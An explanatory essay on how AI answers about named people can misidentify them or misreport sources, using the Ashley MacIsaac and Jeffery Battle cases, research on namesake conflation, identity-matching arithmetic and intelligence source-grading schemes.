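# Conveying uncertainty in AI answers that make consequential claims about named people

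## The problem: acting on what an AI says about a person

AI assistants and search engines now write answers to questions about named people. A landlord can ask whether an applicant has a criminal record and get a few sentences of prose, where a search engine once returned only a list of links. Some of these answers are wrong, and people act on them. In December 2025, organisers cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google summary wrongly presented him as a convicted sex offender. The summary appears to have attributed another man's crimes to him.

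A consequential claim is a statement that could cause someone to lose a job, a home, a contract, their liberty or their reputation if others believe it. The people who act on such claims are often lay decision-makers, such as landlords, recruiters or event organisers with no training in weighing evidence.

### The MacIsaac case

The summary was an AI Overview, a block of text that Google's language models write and that Google Search places above its ordinary results. According to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*, it attributed to MacIsaac convictions for sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor, and a place on the national sex offender registry. His later statement of claim has a slightly different list, which includes assault causing bodily harm, and National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google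 for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) takes from it the further detail of twenty years on a registry. The lists may differ because the texts did: as Gizmodo's *Prominent Canadian Musician Says Gig Was Cancelled After Google AI Overview* points out, Google's system composes an Overview afresh for each search. MacIsaac's real record, by Global News' account, comes to one absolute discharge in 2001 for possessing marijuana. (In Canadian law that is a finding of guilt without a conviction.)

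MacIsaac was to play on 19 December for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, Nova Scotia. Members of the community saw the Overview and complained. In an interview quoted in *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him* (Townsend, 2026), MacIsaac recalled that the chief then wrote to him that the community could not have him because of his "past criminal convictions". The First Nation soon apologised publicly. In a statement reproduced in *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* (Godin), it blamed an "AI-assisted search" and called the affair a case of mistaken identity.

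Whether Google apologised is less clear. The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) reports MacIsaac saying that it did. Townsend reported two weeks later that it had not, and the statement of claim, as quoted by the radio station CKOM, alleges that the company neither contacted MacIsaac nor offered an apology or a full retraction. The later, more formal account is probably more reliable, though it is still one party's allegation. Google did amend its results. Its spokesperson said only, in general terms, that the company learns from cases in which its features misread web content or miss context.

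MacIsaac filed his suit in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026, asking for $1.5 million. He argued that Google had created and operated the Overview and knew or ought to have known that the feature could return untrue information. He dropped the suit on 29 July 2026. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that the notice of discontinuance gives no details and that no court tested any of the claims. Also in July 2026, a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

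Much of this story rests on MacIsaac's own account, so *Incident 1316*, an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harms involving AI, qualifies the contents of the summary with "reportedly" and the mistaken identity with "apparently". The best support from anyone else is the First Nation's apology, because the organisers were well placed to know what they had acted on. Google's correction of its results also supports MacIsaac's account.

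MacIsaac was fairly lucky in how he found out. The organisers told him why they were cancelling, and newspapers took an interest. He has wondered whether other people read something similar and kept quiet, and he suspects that he lost an earlier concert in Mexico because of it. Someone whose rental application is rejected will often hear no reason, and cannot reconstruct what the landlord read, because the AI may give a different answer when the same question is worded differently.

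### Three questions about any such answer

Reports differ on how much of MacIsaac's name the other man shared. Global News, CKOM and National Post say he shared only the surname. Godin says he had a "similar name", and Townsend, who was working from other outlets' reports, says he had the same name. The surname version is better supported, if only because it appears in the reports based on interviews with MacIsaac, but those reports all rely on him and so do not independently confirm one another.

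If both men were called Ashley MacIsaac, a hurried human reader could have made the same mistake from the same articles. If they shared only a surname, the articles presumably gave a different first name, and the system discarded the detail that would have distinguished them. Either way, the system conflated the two men, merging facts about both into one description.

An AI's answer about a person can go wrong in three separate ways. It can describe the wrong person, rely on poor sources, or misreport what its sources say. In an invented example, a housing officer asks an assistant whether an applicant called Martin Hale has a criminal record, and the assistant replies that Martin Hale has a conviction for fraud. The conviction may belong to another Martin Hale, who lives two towns away. The sources may concern the applicant but consist of an anonymous forum post, or of a newspaper story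 that nobody updated after he won his appeal. Or the story may be accurate and concern the applicant, who gave evidence at the trial as a witness, but the assistant has mistaken him for the defendant.

Identity uncertainty is doubt about whether the person in the source is the person in the question. Sourcing uncertainty is the remaining doubt, about whether the sources are reliable, independent of each other and current, and whether the answer summarises them correctly. The distinction matters because evidence that settles one doubt may not reduce the other at all. A court's own record of a fraud conviction is about as good as a source can be, but the officer can learn nothing from it about an applicant who merely has the same name as the defendant. More sources can even make matters worse, because ten accurate articles about the wrong Martin Hale look like strong corroboration but are all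 irrelevant. Something like this seems to have happened to MacIsaac, if the articles about the other man were true.

The doubts also compound. Suppose the officer is 90% sure that the sources describe the applicant, 90% sure that they are right if they do, and 90% sure that the assistant has reported them faithfully if both of those hold. The chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves about a 27% chance that at least one does not.

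### Where the answer comes from

An assistant can answer a question about Martin Hale in two ways, and the first is from memory. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. What it learns is spread across billions of numerical settings, with no file on Martin Hale to look up. When asked about him, it generates a likely continuation of the question. That continuation is usually true for a famous person, who appears many thousands of times in the training text. A private individual may appear twice or never, but the model can still produce a plausible sentence with a name, an offence, a court and a year.

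The other way is retrieval. The system turns the question into one or more searches and gives the model the text of matching pages or passages, which the model uses to write its answer. AI Overviews work this way. Retrieval gives the reader something to check and brings in facts that are newer than the model's training. However, a search finds pages that contain certain words, and "Hale", "fraud" and the name of a county can all appear on a page about somebody else. The model may then combine passages about different people, or fill a gap between them from its training, and the finished paragraph may not show where it did so.

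A reader who gets a list of links has to work out how they relate, but can at least see two separate headlines and may wonder whether they concern the same man. Clifton van der Linden, a researcher on AI misinformation whom Gizmodo quotes, describes search engines as turning from "information navigators to narrators". A search engine that narrates has already combined the stories by the time the reader sees its answer.

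Readers can also learn little about the strength of the evidence from how fluently an AI answer is written. They are used to judging how much a speaker knows by how hesitant the speaker sounds, and a neighbour who half remembers a court case will usually sound unsure. A language model learns fluency from text in general, so it can write just as fluently when it has little evidence about a particular person. "Martin Hale has a conviction for fraud" reads the same whether it rests on a court register, one misread article or nothing. Developers can train a model to express doubt and have the system show its sources, but the doubt has to be based on some estimate of the evidence.

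### Warnings, and what it means to heed one

AI answers commonly express doubt through hedges and disclaimers. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the commitment to a particular claim, such as "possibly" or "I'm not sure, but". A disclaimer is a general notice that the system can make mistakes. National Post notes that many AI Overviews end with a disclaimer that AI responses may include mistakes. It is unclear whether the people who complained about MacIsaac saw such a notice. He told the newspaper that small disclaimers are not what people see when they type in a name.

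The same paper found that by May 2026, a search for the other man's offences brought up a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician. Unlike a disclaimer, a warning like this identifies the particular mistake to look out for, but this one came months after the concert.

A hedge is useful only if it reflects how likely the claim is to be true. An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its claims that are correct. For example, about 80 of every 100 claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. An assistant that attaches "possibly" to everything is little more help than one that never does, because the word no longer separates weak claims from strong ones. Calibration describes many claims taken together, so the housing officer cannot use it to determine whether the claim about this Martin Hale is one of the 80 that are true or one of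 the 20 that are false.

Two further terms, overreliance and automation bias, describe the reader's side and are easy to confuse. Overreliance is accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong. Automation bias, which leads to overreliance, is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, or even despite contrary evidence. Psychologists have studied this bias in pilots and other users of automated equipment. A person can over-rely without it, for instance when no reasonable check would have exposed the error.

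A warning should change what readers do. They should check more, or decide differently, when the claim is wrong, and still use the claim when it is right. Both effects are necessary, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that an assistant tells housing officers, in 100 separate cases, that an applicant has a conviction, and that 20 of these answers are wrong. Without a warning, the officers act on all 100 and treat 20 people as having records that they do not have. Now suppose that a warning makes the officers ignore half of the answers, right and wrong alike. They avoid 10 of the errors, but they also discard 40 of the 80 correct answers. Of the 50 answers they still act on, 10 are wrong, which is the same 20% as before, so the warning has made them more suspicious but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

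By contrast, an effective warning might lead the officers to check dates of birth and drop 16 of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 4 of the right ones. They would then act on 80 answers, of which 4 (5%) are wrong. The same disclaimer under every answer does not help the officers see which ones to doubt, so any improvement has to come from the checks it prompts. A well-calibrated hedge can help them identify wrong answers even without checking, because it appears more often on false claims.

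A reader can report trusting an assistant less after a warning and still not heed the warning. The officer might lower the assistant's trustworthiness rating from six to four on a seven-point scale and still turn Martin Hale away the same afternoon. The organisers in Nova Scotia could have heeded a warning simply by asking MacIsaac about the convictions before they cancelled.

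## Establishing which person the sources describe

A housing officer who asks an assistant whether Martin Hale has a criminal record knows which Martin Hale they mean, because they have his application. The assistant receives only the name, so it needs more information to identify him.

### How two people become one

A model can conflate people who share a name even when its sources are accurate and it invents nothing. If a search on the name returns pages about several people, the model may combine them into one description because the question was about one person.

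The wording of a query does not show that more than one person has the name. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on detecting ambiguous questions, labels such cases "knowledge-dependent". A question about Billy Preston looks clear to anyone who does not know that a musician and a basketball player share the name. Wikipedia lists both of them, but it has no list of the people named Martin Hale in one region.

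In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) took 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia, retrieved the five best-matching passages for each name, and told language models to write a biography from them. The passages for each name covered about 2.2 people on average. For "Dick Hanley", Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat merged two men, giving the birth year of a swimmer (1936) and the death year of a man in American football (1970).

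Human annotators then compared how many people each biography seemed to describe with how many it drew on. Llama's biographies seemed to describe one person but used facts about 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT did much better, with biographies that seemed to describe 2.2 people and drew on 2.3. Both models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date. But the test was also easier than working from the open web, because Wikipedia often puts a label such as "(swimmer)" in a page's title.

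The usual ways of checking an answer can miss this error. One common method splits a text into single claims and looks each one up. Llama's biographies were 94.8% accurate by that method, but only 78.4% accurate when annotators required all the claims that seemed to be about one person to be true of the same person. Checking citations has the same weakness. An officer could click every link under an answer about Martin Hale, find that each page supports its sentence, and still not notice that the pages are about two different men. The officer needs to look for the place where the text slips from one person to another, which *Molecular Facts* (2024) calls the "entity switch point".

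A system can also make the opposite error and fail to recognize that two sources describe the same person. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) explains that one name can refer to several people and that one person can appear under several names. The applicant may be "Marty Hale" in one report and "M. J. Hale" in another, so a system that requires an exact match could find his conviction and miss the report of his successful appeal.

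### Battle v. Microsoft

Jeffery Battle's case shows the process clearly because his court complaint quotes the AI's text. Battle is a US Air Force veteran who teaches and writes as "the Aerospace Professor". In 2023, while promoting his autobiography, he learned that Microsoft's search engine Bing was presenting him as a convicted terrorist.

Browning (2026), in a law review article on libel by chatbots, reprints a paragraph about a man named Battle that Bing placed above its search results. The paragraph first describes his company, military service, university post and degrees, all correctly. The next sentence begins "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison" and mentions a guilty plea for seditious conspiracy. That sentence is about a different man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, who tried to join the Taliban shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

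Each half of the paragraph was true of a different man, but the word "However" implied that both were about the same one. Browning calls this "libel by juxtaposition", to distinguish it from cases in which a model makes something up. Slashdot's *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Sued for Libel Over Its AI-Induced Hallucinations* quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh, who knew of no other website that connected the two men. The mistake therefore seems to have arisen when Bing combined its sources.

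Bing also had enough information to avoid confusing the two men. They spell their first names differently, only the convicted man has a middle name, and the paragraph linked to a Wikipedia page about him. Either the system did not compare these details or it gave them too little weight.

According to the complaint, Battle used Bing's reporting form and received a case number, and the false text disappeared several times but returned in other places. This is roughly what one would expect if a system writes each summary afresh, because deleting one summary leaves the shared name and both sets of pages unchanged. Knowing Machines' *battle v microsoft* notes that Battle asked the court for a remedy that would keep the false information out of Bing "in perpetuity".

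The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) sent his dispute to arbitration under the terms of his Microsoft account, without deciding whether the paragraph was libellous. Other disputes over false AI answers have followed, including Jimmy Keene's suit against Google, covered in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, and two German cases discussed in Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026).

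### How well models tell namesakes apart

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tests how models answer questions about a shared name when given documents about the different people, places or things that have it. The dataset has about 36,000 questions. One is when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. A complete answer gives both periods with the full names, and a partial answer gives one period with the right full name. An ambiguous answer gives one period for "Senator Grundy" without saying which man it means. A merged answer treats the two men as one, as when a small Llama model wrote that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. A model can also give no answer.

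GPT-4 gave complete answers in 58% of cases when the researchers first showed it two worked examples, about 20 percentage points more than without them. The models struggled mostly to keep the documents apart, since all of them did far better when they received only one.

Lee and colleagues consider the merged answer the worst kind, but they accept that an ambiguous answer can be useful when one person with the name is much more likely to be the one in question. That reasoning suits questions about senators much better than questions about housing applicants. "Martin Hale has a conviction for fraud" is ambiguous in their sense, and the officer will assume it refers to the applicant. The officer cannot even assume that it refers to the best-known Martin Hale. When the models in Chiang and Lee's test wrote about only one person from passages covering several with the same name, that person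 was the one with the most-visited Wikipedia page only about half the time.

Newer models still overlook namesakes. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, then among the strongest models, with a search tool on questions that take several steps to answer. GPT-5 found exactly the right set of answers for 13% of the questions with an ambiguous name and 21% of the others. The test is very demanding, since a typical ambiguous question has about ten correct answers. Many of the shared names are film titles, and models have improved since. Most answers from the tested models were right, and the main failure was leaving some out, so the scores don't measure how often a model would accuse the wrong person. They are still a reason to doubt an assistant that finds one Martin Hale and writes as if there were no others.

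The test in *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) is closer to the officer's problem. Two Claude models had to decide whether each of 372 pairs of researcher entries described one person. The entries in each pair shared a surname, a first initial and at least two coauthors. The models agreed on only 157 pairs, and on 96 of those both were unsure. Both confidently called seven pairs the same person, but one of the seven was wrong. Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim are different people whose shared coauthors misled both models. Seven pairs are too few to give an error rate, but the mistake shows why a second model's agreement may add little, as both can rely on the same misleading clue.

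Models do much better with structured records. In *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a fairly small model matched records from sanctions lists with an F1 score, which reflects both false matches and missed ones, of 98%. It was instructed to look for contradictions in details such as dates and identity numbers, and to treat two records as the same person or organisation if it found none. This rule suits records full of such details, but it would work very badly for a newspaper story that gives only a name and a county, because every Martin Hale in the county would count as a match.

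A model can also withhold a verdict when people share a name, as a checking agent in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) mostly did. The agent contradicted the reference labels only a few times, mostly in cases involving namesakes, where it should also have withheld a verdict.

### The arithmetic of a match

Suppose five men called Martin Hale live in the region and one of them has a conviction for fraud. If the officer knows only the applicant's name and region, the applicant is equally likely to be any of the five, so the chance that he is the convicted man is 20%.

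Now suppose that a newspaper report gives the convicted man's age, and that it fits the applicant. The convicted man is sure to fit. If each of the other four has a 1 in 10 chance of fitting too, then on average 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 of them will. The chance that the applicant is the convicted man becomes

1/(1 + 4 × 0.1) = 1/1.4, or about 71%.

The age match makes it much more likely that the applicant is the man the sources describe, but in about 29 of every 100 such cases he would still be someone else. Using 71% instead of the 90% assumed earlier for identity lowers the chance that the whole answer is right from 73% to about 58%.

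More generally, the chance is 1/(1 + (*n* − 1) × *q*), where *n* is the number of men with the name and *q* is the chance that a given one of the others would match on the details checked. The table gives this chance for the five Martin Hales, with invented values of *q* and one detail checked at a time.

| Detail that matches, besides name and region | Chance that another Martin Hale matches too | Chance that the applicant is the convicted man |
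|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| Town | 1 in 4 | 50% |
| Broad occupation | 1 in 5 | 56% |
| Approximate age | 1 in 10 | 71% |
| Middle name | 1 in 20 | 83% |
| Year of birth | 1 in 60 | 94% |
| Full date of birth | 1 in 20,000 | Over 99.9% |

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The five men are all the Martin Hales there are, and the applicant and the convicted man are both among them. With ten men, the age match gives only 53%.
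- Each of the five is equally likely to apply. If the convicted man is in prison he probably has not applied at all, while a man recently released may be more likely than the others to need a home.
- Both ages are correct. A misprint in the newspaper could rule out the right man or let in the wrong one.
- The 1 in 10 is realistic. First names go in and out of fashion, so men called Martin may well be close in age. If each of the other four had a 3 in 10 chance of fitting, the result would be 45%.

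Combining details quickly makes a match more certain if the details are independent. Age and middle name together give 1/(1 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.05), or 98%. But age and year of birth are nearly the same fact, so multiplying their probabilities would count it twice. Counting a detail that was already in the query would be a similar mistake. If the officer searched for "Martin Hale" and the name of the county, the search selected pages that mention the county, so finding it on them is no further evidence.

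### What each identifier can do

A full date of birth is by far the best of these details. *ProfileFoundry* (2026) reports 7 repeated combinations of name and birth date in a collection of artificial personal profiles, compared with 1,038 of name and city of birth. These figures partly reflect how the developers generated the profiles, but the gap is so large that real data would probably show one too. However, newspapers usually print only an age. When the dates match, the remaining risk comes mainly from clerical errors and from details that a system copied from the wrong page.

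Middle names distinguish people well, and should have distinguished the two Battles. But many reports leave them out, so a missing middle name doesn't suggest that two sources describe different people. Places are weaker evidence because people move. Occupations are more useful when they are unusual. "Fiddler" would have distinguished MacIsaac from almost anyone else with his name, but "manager" would do little to identify Martin Hale.

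A photograph can settle the question if the officer has met the applicant and the photograph really shows the man in the story, but a news report can carry a picture of the wrong person. Browning cites an Arkansas newspaper that illustrated a report of the lawyer Eugene Fitzhugh's indictment with a picture of another lawyer, J. Michael Fitzhugh. AI systems also have trouble finding the right photograph. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave various systems the names and affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Almost none of the ordinary assistants found even one correct photograph, and human experts succeeded for only 40% of the people.

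A mismatch is often more informative than a match. If the convicted man was 43 last year and the applicant is 28, and both ages are right, the officer can conclude that they are different people, no matter how many other details agree.

### Who gets the false matches

The number of people who share a name matters as much as the details. If fifty Martin Hales lived in the region, the same age match would give a probability of 1/(1 + 49 × 0.1), or only 17%. There would also be 49 men, rather than four, who could be mistaken for the convicted one, a risk that a man with a unique name hardly faces.

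Some groups therefore face more of this risk than others. Roughly a fifth of South Koreans have the surname Kim. If two people are picked at random from such a population, the chance that both are called Kim is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Where the most common surname covers 1% of people, the equivalent chance is 0.01%, which is 400 times smaller. Given names reduce the overlap, but only if the sources print them in full and the system uses them, which both models failed to do for Jeongheon and Jaeik Kim. That one case doesn't establish how large the disparity is in practice, but the arithmetic shows that a disparity can arise even if every group has the same rate of convictions and the software treats all names alike.

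Names from other alphabets often have several English spellings, so a developer may tell a system to ignore small differences when matching names. The system will then find more of the reports about a person, but also more reports about other people, which can make misidentification more likely.

### Asking, listing and showing the match

An assistant that finds a shared name can ask for another identifier before it answers. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that collects the public work of experts, does something similar. It runs one web search and has a language model judge whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person from the candidates, or the program stops if no user is present. This check takes little effort and prevents the tool from combining the work of, say, an economist and a basketball coach. Picking from candidates works best for well-known people, because the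 user can recognise the right one. An officer may not be able to say which of two Martin Hales has applied, but can read a middle name or a year of birth from the form. The assistant should ask for a detail that its sources contain, because a date of birth is no use if every article gives only an age.

The assistant can instead list the candidates separately. *AutoOntic* (2026), a system for organising facts drawn from text, gives its model the rule "When in doubt, keep entities SEPARATE", which is a sensible default for people. If the assistant wrongly splits one man into two entries, the officer may miss a relevant fact but can still join them, whereas if it merges two men, the officer can't tell that the identity was ever in question. However, a list contains only the people the search found. If four of the five Martin Hales have never been in the news, as may be the case, the list will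 contain only the convicted man and look conclusive. Listing candidates also shows the officer the convictions of people who have nothing to do with the application.

A third response is to make the claim and state which identifiers matched and which the assistant did not check. For Martin Hale, it could report that the name, region and approximate age fit, that it has not compared middle names or dates of birth, and that other men in the region have the same name. Including the unchecked details is essential, since a list of matches alone makes the identification seem stronger than it is. This response works even when the officer has no more information to give, but it leaves the officer to do the checking, which is risky given how people treat "possible match" alerts.

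Asking is probably the best of the three when the officer holds an identifier that the sources also give, because it can remove the doubt instead of describing it. The drawback for the applicant is that an officer who types in a date of birth passes it to the company that runs the assistant, and the applicant may not know. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, information about an identified or identifiable person is personal data, and *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists names, birth dates and addresses among the details that identify someone.

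The same details also make it easier to find other facts about him. Chen and colleagues gave AI systems only a person's name and affiliation. The share of reported facts that were true and about the right person ranged from under 1% to 92% across assistants with web search. An agent the researchers built for the purpose reached over 90% for less than $3 a person, and its best versions gathered roughly 100 facts on each. The subjects were academics with long public records, so an ordinary tenant would probably be harder to profile. Even so, a question about one conviction could easily return a man's family, former addresses and photographs.

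The officer can reduce this drawback by giving the assistant fewer details. In the example, the year of birth alone raises the chance to 94%. The day and month are worth asking for only if the remaining 6% matters, as it may when a home is at stake. Better still, the assistant can show the age, middle name and town that its sources give and let the officer compare them with the form. The applicant's details then never leave the office, but this works only if the officer makes the comparison.

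## Grading the sources behind the claim

Even if the housing officer has compared years of birth and is fairly sure that the sources describe the right Martin Hale, the sources may be poor or the assistant may have misreported them. The assistant has to grade the sources before it words the claim, because "has a conviction" and "was once accused" need different evidence, and adding "possibly" to the wrong claim does not correct it.

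### What a source descriptor covers

Officials who read US intelligence reports can seldom check the raw material themselves, so analysts have to describe it for them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules in its January 2015 directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, usually called Intelligence Community Directive 206 or ICD 206.

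Under ICD 206, analysts must cite a source each time a specific judgment depends on it and add a source descriptor, a brief prose account of what makes that source good or bad evidence. The descriptor can cover the source's accuracy, completeness, expertise, motives, possible bias and access to the facts, and whether the information is still current. ODNI's *ICD 203*, a companion directive better known for its list of probability words, also directs analysts to use these descriptors.

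For a forum post about Martin Hale, a descriptor might read "anonymous poster who says Hale owes him money and does not explain how he knows about the conviction". For a newspaper story, it might read "court reporter who attended the first hearing in 2019; the paper has published nothing about the case since". These descriptors are more useful to the officer than "reliable" or "unreliable" because they show what could be wrong and what to check.

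Some of the directive's smaller rules also suit AI answers. Analysts should cite the most original source that contains the information. If readers who opened the source would not see why it matters, the analyst has to explain why. An assistant should likewise explain a report's relevance if the report describes only "a local man, 43" and the name comes from another page. Analysts must also keep, for at least a year, a record of any source that may change or vanish, such as a web page. Hale would need such a record to challenge what the officer read. According to Pangea Research's website, a December 2024 supplement, ICS 206-01, deals with social media posts, AI tools and data that companies have repackaged.

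### The Admiralty grid

NATO's system, which the British Admiralty's intelligence division devised during the Second World War, does a similar job with two characters. A letter grades the source, mainly on its record, and a number grades the particular piece of information.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
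| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

As pangearesearch's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* explains, a B2 report comes from a source with a strong record and fits other reporting, but nobody has independently confirmed it.

Separate scores are useful because good sources can be wrong. If a usually reliable local paper reports that a court convicted Hale, but the court's record shows an acquittal, the paper's report is a B5. The anonymous post is an F6 if there is nothing to compare it with. F means that nobody knows the source's record, as with many pages about private individuals, so it is not a worse grade than E. The grid doesn't cover whether a source is about the right person, so an assistant has to judge that separately.

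Analysts do not apply the grid very consistently. Baker and colleagues found in 1968 that people assigning grades mostly kept to matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Miron and colleagues suggested in 1978 that graders used the source's grade as a clue to the information's grade. If so, the second grade adds little to the first.

People who read the grades are also inconsistent in how they interpret them. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains two tasks. In one, they chose which of two camps the enemy was more likely to attack, based on reports with different grades. In the other, they gave a probability for each grade. The two sets of answers conflicted in about a third of cases, and the vast majority of the captains were inconsistent at least some of the time.

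In more recent experiments, 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public rated the quality of information from its grades alone. Both groups gave higher ratings when either score was better. The analysts thought information graded E1 was more likely to be accurate than information graded A5, but they rated A5 as more trustworthy. An assistant that calls a source "trustworthy" may therefore distract the officer from doubts about the information. An untrained officer would also probably take F for the worst grade. The grid seems better suited to sorting evidence inside the system than to labelling the answer, where the officer needs the reasons in words.

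### From rumour to expunged record

A source's grade only makes sense for one exact statement. A court's list of hearings may be excellent evidence that prosecutors charged Hale with fraud, but it is weak evidence that he committed it. The main stages of a criminal case establish different things, and later events can make them out of date in different ways. The details vary between countries.

| Status | What it establishes | What may have happened since |
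|---|---|---|
| Rumour | People repeat the story, but nobody identifiable stands behind it | Someone may have traced or disproved it |
| Accusation | An identifiable person alleges it, for example to the police | The accuser may have withdrawn it, or the police may have closed the case |
| Charge | The authorities have formally accused him, on less proof than a conviction needs | Prosecutors may have dropped it, or a trial may have ended |
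| Conviction | He pleaded guilty, or a court found his guilt proved | An appeal court may have overturned it |
| Acquittal | The prosecution did not prove his guilt, and he is legally not guilty | Usually nothing, though some countries allow appeals or retrials |
| Expunged record | A court or a law has erased or sealed the record | Old news reports may still be online |

Some outcomes don't match any single row. MacIsaac's absolute discharge was a finding of guilt without a conviction, and losing a civil suit over fraud is not a criminal conviction. Vague verbs hide these differences, since "linked to a fraud case" could describe the defendant, the victim or a witness.

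"Prosecutors charged Hale with fraud in 2019" remains true after a jury acquits him, but an officer who reads only that sentence will probably assume he is guilty. An assistant that mentions a charge should therefore give the latest known stage of the case in the same sentence.

Expungement is a different problem because the source can be excellent. A newspaper's report of a conviction may be accurate and easy to find long after a court has expunged the record. Grading the report can establish that the conviction happened, but not whether the assistant should repeat it. In many places the law restricts how landlords and employers may use such information.

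### Copies and old reports

Ten pages that copy one report count as one source. Suppose that a conviction and an acquittal are equally likely before any reports, and that reporters get the verdict right nine times in ten. One report of a conviction makes a conviction 90% likely. Nine copies of that report leave the probability at 90%, but if a second reporter, working independently, also reports a conviction, it rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%.

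AI tools can make copies look like separate sources. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia University's Tow Center in March 2025, describes a test of eight AI search tools, some of which cited copies on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original articles. Perplexity Pro did so for three of ten articles from the Texas Tribune. If an assistant cites both the original and a copy, the reader sees two links and two publishers. Identical quotations, a news agency's name and shared misspellings are signs that two pages have one origin.

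For example, several articles cover a 2026 test of Google's AI Overviews by the company Oumi. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) appears on Oumi's own website. The Decoder covered the test in *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, and the Miami Herald reprinted a New York Times article about it. All of these articles depend on Oumi's measurements, so together they are one source for the results.

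AI-written pages are harder to trace. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports evidence of AI-generated text among the pages that four AI search engines cited when asked 712 questions. The evidence comes from detection software, which makes mistakes. Still, an AI-written page about Hale could repeat an earlier AI's error, and a second assistant could then cite the page as confirmation.

A report can also be true when it is published and misleading later. Suppose a newspaper covers the charge against Hale in March 2019 but not his acquittal the following year. An assistant that finds the page in 2026 and writes that he "faces a fraud charge" is six years out of date. The date on the page can obscure this, because it may be the date the site copied or edited the story. ICD 206 calls for a descriptor when a source's information is much older or newer than its publication date. An assistant should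 likewise give the date of the event and check for later developments in the case.

### Invented, unsupportive and unsuitable sources

An AI's citation can fail because the source does not exist, does not support the claim, or supports it but is a poor authority for it.

Invented sources are the easiest to catch, since the link usually leads nowhere. In the Tow Center test, researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search would have found each article within its first three results. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's citations, 154 led to error pages. ChatGPT named the wrong article 134 times, but only 15 of its 200 answers expressed any doubt. Few people use an assistant this way, and all of the tools have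 changed since.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked links supplied by ten AI systems. Between 3% and 13% of the links did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These pages probably never existed, though the archive may have missed some real ones. When three models could use a link-testing tool while they wrote, confirmed dead links fell below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, though most of those probably worked. Developers can therefore remove most invented links fairly easily.

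A link test does not catch a real page that fails to support the claim. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project of the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants gave to news questions. Serious sourcing problems were the most common kind and affected 31% of answers, from 15% for Copilot and Perplexity to 72% for Gemini. They included missing and invented sources as well as sources that did not support the claim. The prompts asked for the broadcasters' own material, which may have made sourcing harder than usual, and the journalists were judging the use of their own organisations' work.

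In one of the EBU's examples, ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky, although the page it cited had the right name. In another, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. An AI that reasoned the same way about Martin Hale would conclude from a failed search that he had a clean record.

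In the largest recent test, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims, did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. The unsupported share could be as low as about 5%, because the researchers did not collect the social media pages that Google cited. But about half of the searches were about sport, and Overviews may well do worse on private individuals, who have fewer and poorer sources. The 89% is close to the 90% chance assumed earlier that an assistant reports its sources on Hale faithfully, though a claim that the cited pages don't support can still be true.

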